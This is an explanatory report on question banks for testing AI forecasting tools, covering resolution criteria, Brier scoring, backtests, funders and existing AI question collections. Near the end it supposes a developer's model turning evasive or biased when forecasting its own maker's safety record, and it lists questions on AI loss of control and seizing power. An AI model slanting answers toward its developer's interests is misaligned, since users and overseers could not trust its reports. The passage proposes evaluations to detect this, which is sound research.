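# Question banks on AI progress and governance for testing AI forecasting and reasoning tools

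## What is a question bank on AI, and how does it test a reasoning tool?

A question bank on AI is a maintained collection of forecasting questions about artificial intelligence, such as how much computing power developers will use, what their systems will be able to do, how the companies will behave, which rules governments will pass, and what accidents will happen. Each question has written rules for deciding its answer. People and, increasingly, AI systems answer with probabilities or numerical estimates. Once the outcomes are known, anyone with the forecasts can work out who came closest.

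People want to use question banks for testing because they increasingly rely on epistemic tools, which are AI systems that help them find out what is true or likely (forecasters, research assistants, policy analysts). Before relying on such a tool for a view of where AI is heading, they would like to know whether it is trustworthy. A bank can provide one kind of evidence, a record of how the tool's forecasts compared with what happened. It is much less clear whether that record can be available in time, and whether it is relevant to the decisions people care about.

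### The parts of a question

Most of the text of a good question defines what is being forecast and how the answer will be decided. One example is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which opened in September 2025 on a public forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND. Forecasters give the probability that an American developer will train an AI model with at least 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that make up a training run) by 1 June 2027, and a separate probability for developers elsewhere. RAND will rely first on developers' own statements and then on estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs. If Epoch stops publishing estimates and the developers make no statement, RAND's staff will consult experts. RAND will void the question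 if it turns out that someone had already published such a model before the question opened.

Forecasters call these written rules the resolution criteria, and the decision the resolution. A question is void when nobody can score it, because its terms stopped applying or no answer could be established. Staff at Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, resolve a question as Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. They annul a question when it is clear what happened but the wording didn't provide for it. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers understand the question differently, at least one of them will get an unfair score.

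Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether events met its criteria. Metaculus says that "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because nobody has settled how to tell one type of AI goal from another. The usual fix is a definition that people can apply, even if it looks arbitrary. For example, the *Long list of AI questions*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a "leading lab" as one that has, within the last two years, carried out a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest at the time.

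Many published predictions about AI lack this apparatus. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no change to its underlying model. The headline doesn't specify which agent, which tasks or who will measure the result, and the people who made the prediction will also grade it.

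Questions on the five usual subjects look roughly like this:

- On compute: will a developer outside the United States train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027? (This is half of RAND's question.)
- On capabilities: will METR's time horizon exceed a given number of hours in 2026? METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, here 50%. The question belongs to a market on the play-money site Manifold about *What will happen in 2026 related to* AI.
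- On company conduct: will OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026? The 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) gave this 2.5%.
- On regulation: will the US government deem, before 2026, that somebody has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP? The crowd on Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) was at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so those forecasters never got a score for it.
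- On incidents: will an AI system escape its developers' control in 2026 and directly cause more than $100 million in damage? Another Manifold market, *Will there be an AI loss of control*, has this one, with public incident databases, court documents and major news outlets among its sources.

### Running a test

A ministry testing an AI forecaster (an AI system that gives probabilities or numerical estimates for future events) would start by fixing the questions before seeing any of the tool's answers, so that nobody can later drop the ones it answered badly. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a public benchmark that works this way. Every two weeks, its software draws 1,000 questions from a much larger bank. AI teams receive them only 24 hours before forecasts are due, which leaves little time to game the test. When a system skips a question, the organisers enter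 the human crowd's forecast, or 50% if there is none, so a developer cannot build a good record by answering only the easy questions.

Next the tester records each forecast with its date and the exact version of the tool, including the prompt and search engine, because the same model may forecast quite differently if either changes. For its FutureEval tests, Metaculus runs every major model with one fixed prompt and names each account after the model and the search provider, as in "metac-gpt-4o+asknews". It also counts only forecasts from the first year after a model's debut, since performance tends to decline as the training data age.

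Once the deadline passes, someone other than the tool's maker should resolve the questions, which takes time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert resolve 100 questions by hand, with AI help and careful checking, at an average of 13 minutes each. Judged against those answers, their automatic resolver made four mistakes. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, so they have a stake in automation. Even a few wrong answers in a hundred can affect the comparison when two tools have similar scores.

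### Scoring the forecasts

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the forecast on question i, and oᵢ is that question's outcome. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

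Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score on that question is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p, so overstating or understating one's confidence makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

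Here are two invented tools on five invented questions:

| Question | Outcome | Tool A | A's squared error | Tool B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.60 | 0.1600 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Mean | | | **0.0605** | | **0.1300** |

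Tool A looks twice as good as tool B, but if question 1 alone had gone the other way, B would have won with 0.17 to A's 0.1805. And if B's probabilities were exactly right and the five events were independent, A would be the worse forecaster but would still beat B about 36% of the time. Each question yields only a Yes or No, as Bosse and colleagues point out, so it takes a great many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

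ForecastBench (2025) reports that in the 2024 human survey, the median forecast of superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096, while the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121. The confidence intervals around the two scores overlap, but the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because both groups answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question removes much of the luck. Comparing scores across different sets of questions is riskier because one set may be easier. For example, the Metaculus crowd scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, but this does not show that it was more accurate than the general public or less accurate than the superforecasters. ForecastBench's leaderboard now adjusts for difficulty and uses a scale on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% matches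 an uninformed guess.

A Brier score mixes two virtues that a user might want to see separately. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Refinement is the ability to tell the events that will happen from those that won't. Bosse and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bins by probability and split the score as follows:

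Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Bin k contains nₖ forecasts with a mean of fₖ, oₖ is the fraction of those events that happened, and ō is the fraction that happened overall. The first term is the calibration error, the second is refinement, and the third depends only on the questions. About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who gave 29% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.207, with no refinement. A good calibration chart on its own is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. The actual results show a milder version of the same problem. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but it had lower refinement (0.067 against 0.076) and a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149).

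### What counts as a good score

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline is to give the same guess for every question. For quantities that grow steadily, a trend line is harder to beat. RAND noted that the largest known model in September 2025 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the threshold in its question, with about 20 months left before the deadline. The trend would pass 10^27 in time if the doubling time were less than those 20 months, and RAND cites a doubling time of about six months for the decade to 2022. A tool that gives a high probability of Yes has therefore shown only that it can extend a trend. TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines* serve the same purpose in numerical forecasting. They are simple rules included on the leaderboard as a minimum standard, and a model that loses to them is probably set up incorrectly.

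A human crowd is much harder to beat. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* presents a new AI forecaster and compares it and its rivals with a baseline that uses no language model. The baseline is the crowd's estimate where one exists and a prior drawn from past data elsewhere. Only the new system beat it by a significant margin. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found 442 forecasters on ForecastBench, as of August 2026, that scored worse on market questions than the market price they had received with the question, and none that scored reliably better. A tool can also match the crowd by copying the price, in which case a respectable score is no evidence of the tool's own reasoning. Testers who want to measure reasoning therefore have to hide the crowd's answer from the tool, as the organisers did in *FutureEval Spring results*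 when they hid the professional forecasters' answers from the bots.

### Forward-looking tests and backtests

The procedure described so far is a forward-looking test, in which nobody knows the answers when the tool makes its forecasts. A backtest, also called pastcasting, uses questions that have already resolved and denies the tool any later information. *Agentic Forecasting* reports its main results on 400 such questions. Backtesting is attractive because a tester can get a result the same day and run the test again for every new model.

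The drawback is the risk of leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches a tool that is not supposed to have it. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench around questions about future events for this reason. They argue that developers' stated knowledge cut-offs are often estimates, and that later training can introduce newer facts. They add that fixed question sets become outdated as cut-offs advance.

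Some tests fall between the two. Bosse and colleagues gathered and saved their web research in October 2025, before most of the answers existed. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of the year, they gave the model the saved research and a false date, and had it forecast as though it were still October. This let them test the newer model without starting again with new questions, but they had to trust that its training data did not include the autumn's events.

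### Two uses of one bank

People use these banks to learn about AI's future or to learn which forecasters to trust. For the second purpose, a forecast matters only as evidence of how good the forecaster is. A question that serves one purpose can be nearly worthless for the other.

An important question can be a poor test of forecasting tools. One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved within its borders by 31 July 2026*. A Yes would have been major news, but most sensible forecasters would give a probability close to zero, and if the answer is No, forecasts of 1% and 3% differ by only 0.0008 on the Brier score. Questions that take years to resolve have the same problem. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, the event must cause at least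 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The crowd's median forecast of 75% is useful to people who write safety rules, but the question can't help anyone choose between two tools this year.

A question can also be of some use for ranking tools but bear very little on where AI is going. One item in Manifold's market on AI in 2026 is whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, will have a new book available to order during the year. It resolves quickly, and a tool that researches the matter should do better than one that guesses.

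Bosse and colleagues treat a question's ability to separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones as primary and its relevance to decisions as secondary, since relevance depends on who is deciding. They also rule out questions such as whether Apple's share price will pass a given level, because no forecaster should be expected to beat an efficient market consistently, though an investor might care about little else. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but a ministry that relied on such a benchmark for foresight would find that it left out questions the ministry wanted answered.

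### What the score leaves out

Metaculus argues that forecasting accuracy shows how far to trust an AI system when it calls an event likely or a risk negligible, and that forecasting draws on planning, causal analysis and an understanding of motives. The first claim seems right, at least for questions like those in the test. Treating the score as a measure of those broader skills requires a stronger assumption, because most epistemic tools produce much more than probabilities.

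For FutureSearch's question *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, an AI forecaster gave a 78% chance that, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic would either formally state that one of its models had crossed the next danger threshold in its safety policy or activate the matching safeguards. In several paragraphs of argument, the forecaster reported that Anthropic had written in a November 2026 share-offering document that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The forecaster judged that this fell short of the criteria because the statement was about the company and named no model. Its Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.0484 if the answer is Yes and 0.6084 if it is No. Neither score will show whether it read the filing correctly. The question could resolve No merely because Anthropic's lawyers preferred a different phrase,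 even if everything the forecaster told its user about the substance was sound.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark does not test updating forecasts as news arrives or deciding which questions to ask. In the company's trial runs, AI systems assumed data that did not exist and missed the political context that makes a question useful. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in stressing these failures. Bosse and colleagues, whose employer has the opposite interest, estimate that about 96% of their machine-written questions were verifiable and unambiguous. The two findings may well be compatible, because the 96% applies to the 1,499 questions kept from more than 14,000 drafts and measures whether a question can be resolved, which is a lower bar than whether a decision-maker needed it.

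Advice about options is even harder to score. A government that asks an AI policy analyst whether to license large training runs wants to know what would happen with and without licensing. Metaculus can ask this as a pair of conditional questions, "if Yes" and "if No". Once the government has chosen, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition wasn't met and scores only the other. The analyst's forecast for the option the government rejected never gets a score, although the advice depended on it just as much.

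## Why test tools on AI questions rather than on questions in general?

General question banks already exist, and they are far larger than any collection of questions about AI. The argument for keeping a separate record on AI goes roughly like this:

1. Governments and AI companies will have to make important decisions about advanced AI within a short period.
2. The people making those decisions will lean on advice from AI systems.
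3. They should trust a tool's advice about AI only as far as its record on AI questions supports.
4. A record takes calendar time to build, and more AI labour can't shorten the wait.

So someone should start collecting the record now, before the decisions arrive.

The claim about timing is a forecast. *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on AI forecasting and reasoning tools from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), predicts many high-stakes decisions about deploying AI, plausibly under significant time pressure. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden (2024) names some problems on which he would like good AI advice soon, including how likely AI systems are to seize power and what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap. He points out that AI may or may not become good at analysing such problems before it can cause them.

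People will plausibly use AI for advice, since they already do so in law, academia and politics, but they may not look at its track record first. Few organisations have adopted human forecasting with explicit probabilities, even though Finnveden thinks many of its practices are useful. He guesses that these practices don't help outsiders enough to beat established professionals, who change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasters to be adopted more easily because people are used to measuring AI with numbers. But he is unsure whether a test in one domain would persuade anyone whose opinion comes from a gut impression of how smart the model is. If it wouldn't, an AI question bank could be accurate and still have little influence.

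The fourth premise seems the most solid, at least for forward-looking tests. A developer could have a thousand AI agents write questions overnight, but would still have to wait until June 2027 to learn everything that happens by then. Finnveden adds that trust and reputation also take a long time to build, so an institution that wants to be trusted years from now may need to start immediately.

### What Finnveden and Forethought propose

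Finnveden returned to the subject in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He wants frontier AI companies and governments to see early what AI advice can do. They will have privileged access to the best models when AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, and he especially wants their decisions to be well informed. If forecasting tools impress them soon, they may invest in better ones. An early start would also let AI systems and the organisations behind them build a track record that others could later use to judge their trustworthiness.

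His proposed projects include forecasting benchmarks, AI systems that write and resolve large numbers of questions, and technical work on backtests, such as finding reliable ways to date old web pages. He also wants AI companies to start in-house forecasting efforts. He eventually wants governments to get such help too, but guesses that developers should improve the tools elsewhere first because working with governments involves more friction.

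In April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argued that once AI systems do much of the work of building these tools, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power could produce a strong one quickly. The harder problems would be getting people to trust the right tools and obtaining ground truth, an independent signal of whether a tool's answers are correct. Coding agents are good partly because programmers can check whether code works. Forecasts are also fairly easy to check, but it is hard to tell whether a philosophical clarification has clarified anything or merely feels satisfying.

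Forethought recommends starting now on data collection that runs at human speed, because extra AI labour may not speed it up proportionately. Its examples are a dataset of people's judgements about wise decisions and recordings of researchers' internal discussions. For forecasting, it suggests training language models only on data from before strict cut-off dates, which would make backtests more trustworthy. If backtests worked well enough, the case for starting early would be weaker.

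Neither text proposes a bank of AI questions for choosing between tools. Forethought comes closest, suggesting that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on publicly available evaluations. It worries about "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre tool gains users early and keeps them by recommending itself over its rivals. Published scores from an independent tester would give users a reason to switch.

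### Does forecasting skill carry over?

One argument against AI-specific questions is that much of forecasting looks like a general skill: finding out how often similar events happened before, reading the resolution criteria closely, and not overreacting to headlines. Coefficient Giving calls the principles behind accurate forecasting and sound reasoning "fairly universal", and it expected only a minority of the projects it funded to focus directly on global catastrophic risks. A general bank such as ForecastBench also offers many more questions, so testers can distinguish two similar tools much sooner.

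The two approaches go wrong in different ways. Suppose a tester wants to know tool A's average advantage over tool B on AI questions. That advantage differs from A's advantage on general questions by some unknown amount, typically about τ. The difference between the tools' scores on a single question varies around its average with standard deviation σ. If the questions are independent, the typical error in estimating A's advantage on AI is:

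- with N general questions: √(τ² + σ²/N)
- with n AI questions: σ/√n

Adding general questions shrinks only the σ²/N term. If σ were 0.2 and τ were 0.02 on the Brier scale (invented values), a thousand general questions would give a typical error of 0.021, and ten thousand would reduce it only to 0.020. About 90 AI questions would do as well as the thousand general ones. If τ were only 0.005, it would take about 615. Combining both kinds of evidence is sensible. With 90 AI questions, a thousand general ones and τ at 0.02, averaging the two estimates would reduce the error to about 0.015.

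The disagreement therefore turns largely on the size of τ, that is, on how much tools' relative performance changes when the subject changes.

### A comparison across six subjects

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared four language models across six subjects. They gathered about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold covering January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended. They removed thinly traded markets and used another model to discard questions that were too personal or didn't test forecasting, such as "Daily coinflip". From the remaining 392, they sampled 25 questions each on politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics.

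Each model first answered with only the question and its creation date to go on. It then answered again with up to ten news snippets from before that date. Here are the results for technology, the subject closest to AI, and for geopolitics:

| Subject | Model | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news | Brier without news | Brier with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 52% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
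| Technology | DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 48% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Technology | GPT-4.1 | 72% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Technology | GPT-5 | 68% | 68% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Geopolitics | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 80% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Geopolitics | DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 80% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Geopolitics | GPT-4.1 | 88% | 76% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Geopolitics | GPT-5 | 84% | 84% | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Without news, accuracy averaged 68% on technology questions and 85% on geopolitics questions. With news, it fell to 58% and 80%. Karkar and Chopra conclude that forecasting ability depends heavily on the subject.

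These figures are much less certain than they look. An accuracy of 68% on 25 questions means 17 right answers, with a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 25), or 9.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 50% to 86%. The standard error would be 10 points at an accuracy of 50% and 7.3 points at 84%. GPT-5's 16-point gap between geopolitics and technology is a difference of four right answers, or only about 1.3 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, a tester would need about 110 questions in each subject. All four models did better on geopolitics, but they answered the same questions, so this is much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

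The effect of news is just as uncertain. With news, Claude's accuracy on technology questions fell from 68% to 52%, a net loss of four correct answers. The evidence of harm would be clearest if news had turned exactly four right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. Even then, if news were equally likely to help or hurt, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight.

Some of the other gaps are too large to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 scored 88% on geopolitics and 40% on finance, a gap of about four standard errors. But the geopolitics questions may have been easier. If 84% of them resolved No, a program that always answered No would have matched three of the four models on geopolitics.

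GPT-4.1's Brier score of 0.40 on geopolitics is also too high for its 88% accuracy if its probabilities agreed with its answers. Each right answer would then score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average couldn't exceed 0.34. The mismatch probably arose because the prompt asked for Yes or No and a "confidence" between 0 and 1, and the scoring formula treated that number as the probability of Yes. A model that answered No with 85% confidence would have been scored as if it had given Yes an 85% chance.

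Even if the scores were reliable, a difference in difficulty between subjects wouldn't settle which kind of bank to use, because a ministry choosing a tool needs to know whether the tools rank differently on each subject. Claude and GPT-5 had the two lowest Brier scores on both subjects, with and without news, so a ministry that tested only on geopolitics would have shortlisted the same pair. This is mild evidence that forecasting skill is general, though the prompt may have exaggerated the pair's lead. The study also has no AI category, and its technology questions cover software, consumer electronics and the technology business.

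### More recent evidence

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also reports large differences between subjects. The models' average score on its accuracy index, where higher is better, ranged from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health. Web search helped more on technology than on most other subjects, which conflicts with Karkar and Chopra's results. The paper suggests that this is because technology questions often ask whether an announced event, such as a model release, will happen as planned. The decisive evidence is then on company websites, which a search engine finds but a news archive may not contain. By contrast, search lowered one model's score on geopolitics by 4.8 points.

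A tool's weakness on technology questions may come from its sources and disappear when its developer connects a better search engine. This is a reason to test the complete tool, including its search engine, on AI questions, since a general score could hide such a weakness or overstate one that the developer has already fixed.

Knowing a subject well also doesn't seem to guarantee good forecasts about it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models were close to chance at judging whether scientific advances would be realised, with accuracy ranging from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine. Their ability to recognise the mechanism behind an advance, or to estimate its timing, varied much more by field. A tool that can explain how AI training works may therefore still be poor at predicting whether a new training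 method will succeed. But because the models did poorly at judging whether advances would be realised in every field, a question bank covering science broadly would have revealed that weakness without any AI questions.

### What might be unusual about AI

General forecasting skill may carry over badly to AI, partly because AI changes so quickly. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, writes in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Superforecasters earned that title on other subjects, so this is fairly direct evidence that a good general record can make someone seem more reliable on AI than they are. It doesn't show that people with worse general records did better. The institute is now trying to identify the best forecasters on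 AI specifically, which it wouldn't need to do if the general ranking were good enough.

AI also offers forecasters few precedents. Someone forecasting an election can look at dozens of earlier ones, but there is no comparable history of companies deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A tool that relies on historical frequencies could do well on a general bank but have little data for AI questions. Forecasts of nuclear war or a new kind of pandemic face the same problem, and a general bank could include more questions of that sort.

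Even familiar methods may fail on AI's specialised vocabulary. Karkar and Chopra asked whether applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would open in March. One model correctly predicted Yes without news, citing earlier years, but when given news it took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show and predicted No. This is only one example, but a tool could make such mistakes regularly on AI questions even if it almost never made them on election questions.

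A few firms also control many of the outcomes, and a handful of executives can decide when a model comes out or whether a company announces a pause. Forecasting these decisions requires judging what the executives want and how far to believe their announcements. A tool could be good at this without being good at forecasting economic data. Inside information about a company's plans could also make an unskilled forecaster look skilled.

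Some of those firms also build the tools. A general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google may have to forecast its developer's safety record, its rivals' progress or the effect of a law that its developer opposes. Finnveden, in his Forethought essay, would like independent evaluators to ask pairs of similar questions, only one of which involves the developer's commercial interests, and check whether the model becomes more evasive or relies on different sources when it answers that one. A question bank could extend this test to probabilities. For example, evaluators could ask a Google model how likely Google is to publish a promised safety report on time, ask the same about OpenAI, and compare the model's errors over many such pairs.

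The best reason to include AI questions in a test seems to be that they could reveal a bias that appears only when the interests of the tool's maker are involved. Questions about elections or the weather could show that a tool is generally unreliable, but they would not reveal this bias. The bias need not be deliberate, since a model could pick it up from training data full of its developer's own announcements.

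### What funders did

Coefficient Giving made the largest attempt to fund work near this idea. It planned to give about $8–10 million in grants for proposals received by 6 February 2026, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project over six months to two years. Its call covered AI forecasters, automatic question writing, and tests of whether models are truthful and consistent, but did not ask for a bank of AI questions. Applicants proposing another test of forecasting accuracy had to make a strong case that it would improve on ForecastBench, the Metaculus benchmark and similar efforts. Coefficient Giving was more interested in testing whether forecasting tools are relevant to decisions.

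Coefficient Giving also considered whether such work might speed up AI capabilities by producing useful training data or giving developers another benchmark to compete on. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive because the sums were modest and the projects would focus on particular uses rather than on improving the underlying models. It also expected the tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated, and it designed the call to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities. These are reasonable judgements rather than measurements, and they apply less well to some projects than to others. For example, the call invited question sets intended as training data for AI forecasters. The concern is weaker for a bank used only for testing, although developers may still train on its old questions.

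On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still review the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer than planned. It gave no reason in its notice, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the idea was good.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argues that forecasting has not proved useful enough to justify the money that effective altruists spend on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, who has an obvious interest in the matter, replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much difference the work made. The chief executive also conceded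 that the impact had fallen far short of what they had hoped for, but argued that the next few years should show whose AI forecasts deserve trust, and that decision-makers will need support during that time.

The fund seems to have no dedicated successor. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, but that this one has been inactive since 30 March. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted by a University of Washington centre on 19 March, describes the same funder's call for courses, fellowships, conferences and similar programmes. Eligible subjects include AI for epistemics and forecasting. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund, mainly for work on AI safety and governance, with forecasting as a supporting area. The closest match in subject may be Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*,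 which seeks better forecasts of technological developments, "especially those related to AI itself". It also covers benchmark generation, so a question bank might qualify.

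## Which collections of AI questions exist, and what do they cover?

Researchers and forecasting sites have been writing questions about AI since at least 2019, and a new question bank can reuse several of their collections. Nearly all of them wanted to learn about AI's future, so a tester who reuses their questions also inherits choices they made for a different purpose.

### Early collections, 2019 to 2021

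An open database of 76 questions about AI progress dates from about 2019. Its compilers developed it from their work on Metaculus AI, a project on the forecasting site Metaculus, and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse or change it. They took some questions from other sources, including an earlier open set from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and often spent a lot of time tightening the resolution criteria. They also published spreadsheets of historical data and outside estimates, and rated each question for "robustness", meaning how well it avoids the common ways a question can fail to capture what it is meant to.

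One question with a high robustness rating was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. There were three ways for it to resolve Yes:

- Somebody credibly reports that score on a set of problems from a 2019 DeepMind paper.
- A council of experts judges it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
- The council judges, with 95% confidence, that a result on another benchmark is equally impressive.

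The council allows the question to be resolved even if nobody runs the exam. But somebody has to convene the council years later, which is a demanding requirement for a free database. The compilers invited additions by email, but nobody seems to have maintained the collection, and the deadlines in its published examples have all passed. A tester could still reuse the wording with new dates and harder thresholds.

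In December 2020, Metaculus opened a tournament on advances in AI with prizes for accuracy. According to a Metaculus announcement, *Forecasting AI Progress*, each round included questions that would resolve only after Metaculus had judged the tournament and paid the prizes, usually more than two years later. Forecasts on these questions didn't affect anyone's score or ranking, but people had to answer them to qualify for a prize. Metaculus wanted forecasts over many time spans so it could measure how accuracy changes as the deadline gets further away.

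This was a sensible way to collect long-range forecasts without making the winners wait years for their money, but forecasters had to enter a number and earned nothing extra for a careful one. Metaculus promised to keep tracking everyone's performance, and planned to split $6,500 among the five best written analyses of AI's long-term future. The tracking and the writing prizes may have motivated some people, though probably less than prizes for accuracy would have.

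In 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned six questions for professional forecasters. Four were about scores on AI benchmarks, and two compared the computing power behind different countries' and organisations' largest training runs. Six questions are far too few to rank forecasters, but the forecasters gave estimates for each year from 2022 to 2025, so the group could start checking after about a year whether progress was departing from the forecasts.

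### Arb's long list

To get better models of future AI progress, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned a much bigger list from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb published it in December 2023, and one version is titled *AI safety forecasting questions*. The list has 13 groups of questions, on topics including the speed of capabilities progress, regulation and corporate governance, alignment, military uses, warning signs and public opinion.

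Arb gave each question one to three stars for importance and tagged many of the three-star questions by the type of work they need. The questions suited to a forecasting tournament include how many FLOP the largest training run will have used by the start of 2025, 2030 or 2050. Others need a rough estimate, a longer research project or data collection. Arb used a separate tag for questions that look like forecasts but may be impossible to resolve, such as how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. It suggested asking forecasters about some of these anyway, because a considered guess might still help a funder.

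A tester can use only part of this list to score AI tools. For example, 14 items are about what value to give a parameter in a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated when AI might transform the economy, and no future event will show what value someone ought to use. Many other items depend on a "resolution council", a group that would give its best judgement where no data source exists. As with the similar council in the 76-question database, a tester would have to pay the members and then decide how far to trust a score that depends on their opinions.

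Arb recommended that Open Philanthropy put the suitable questions on a forecasting site. It thought the earlier Metaculus tournament had only limited success, and preferred Manifold, where question writers can ask looser questions. Metaculus still developed a subset into a series, The Future of AI, with questions on frontier models, AI companies' safety teams and the EU AI Act. This series was more useful for testing because Metaculus rewrote broad concerns as questions its staff could resolve.

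In August 2024, Metaculus also opened *Conditional Trees*, a set of ten questions about AI risk that came from a study of how to choose informative questions. The set has an end date of 2100.

### Surveys about a single year

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* at a time when commentators disagreed about whether AI progress was hitting a wall. It invited people to forecast "key markers of AI progress" for the year, and people could also forecast on the same questions on Manifold and Metaculus. AI Digest ran another survey for 2026.

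Such surveys are more convenient for testing than most other collections because their deadlines fall within the year. However, AI Digest made every question optional, so two people on its leaderboard might have answered different ones. Individual forecasts are also private by default, and AI Digest shares only summaries or anonymised data. This is enough to compare a tool with the group, but not always with its best forecasters.

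### How LEAP works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a much larger effort by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI began surveying in June 2025 and published the results of three surveys that November. It plans to survey the same people roughly monthly for at least three years (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It wants to find out who is accurate, how opinions change, and whether people who forecast the near future well have distinctive views about the distant future.

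LEAP has three panels:

- 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They comprise 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists.
- 60 superforecasters, mostly people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.
- About 1,400 members of the American public, many of whom had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies.

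FRI looked for the experts a policymaker would be most likely to consult, using lists of highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models, conference attendees and think-tank staff. It also let invited people recommend others. The lists contained about 4,000 names, so the participants are a small fraction and may not be representative. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited. Only 8% of participants worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI weights the answers to correct for these differences and says this barely changes its main results. Weighting can't correct for characteristics FRI didn't measure, such as how much people enjoy forecasting.

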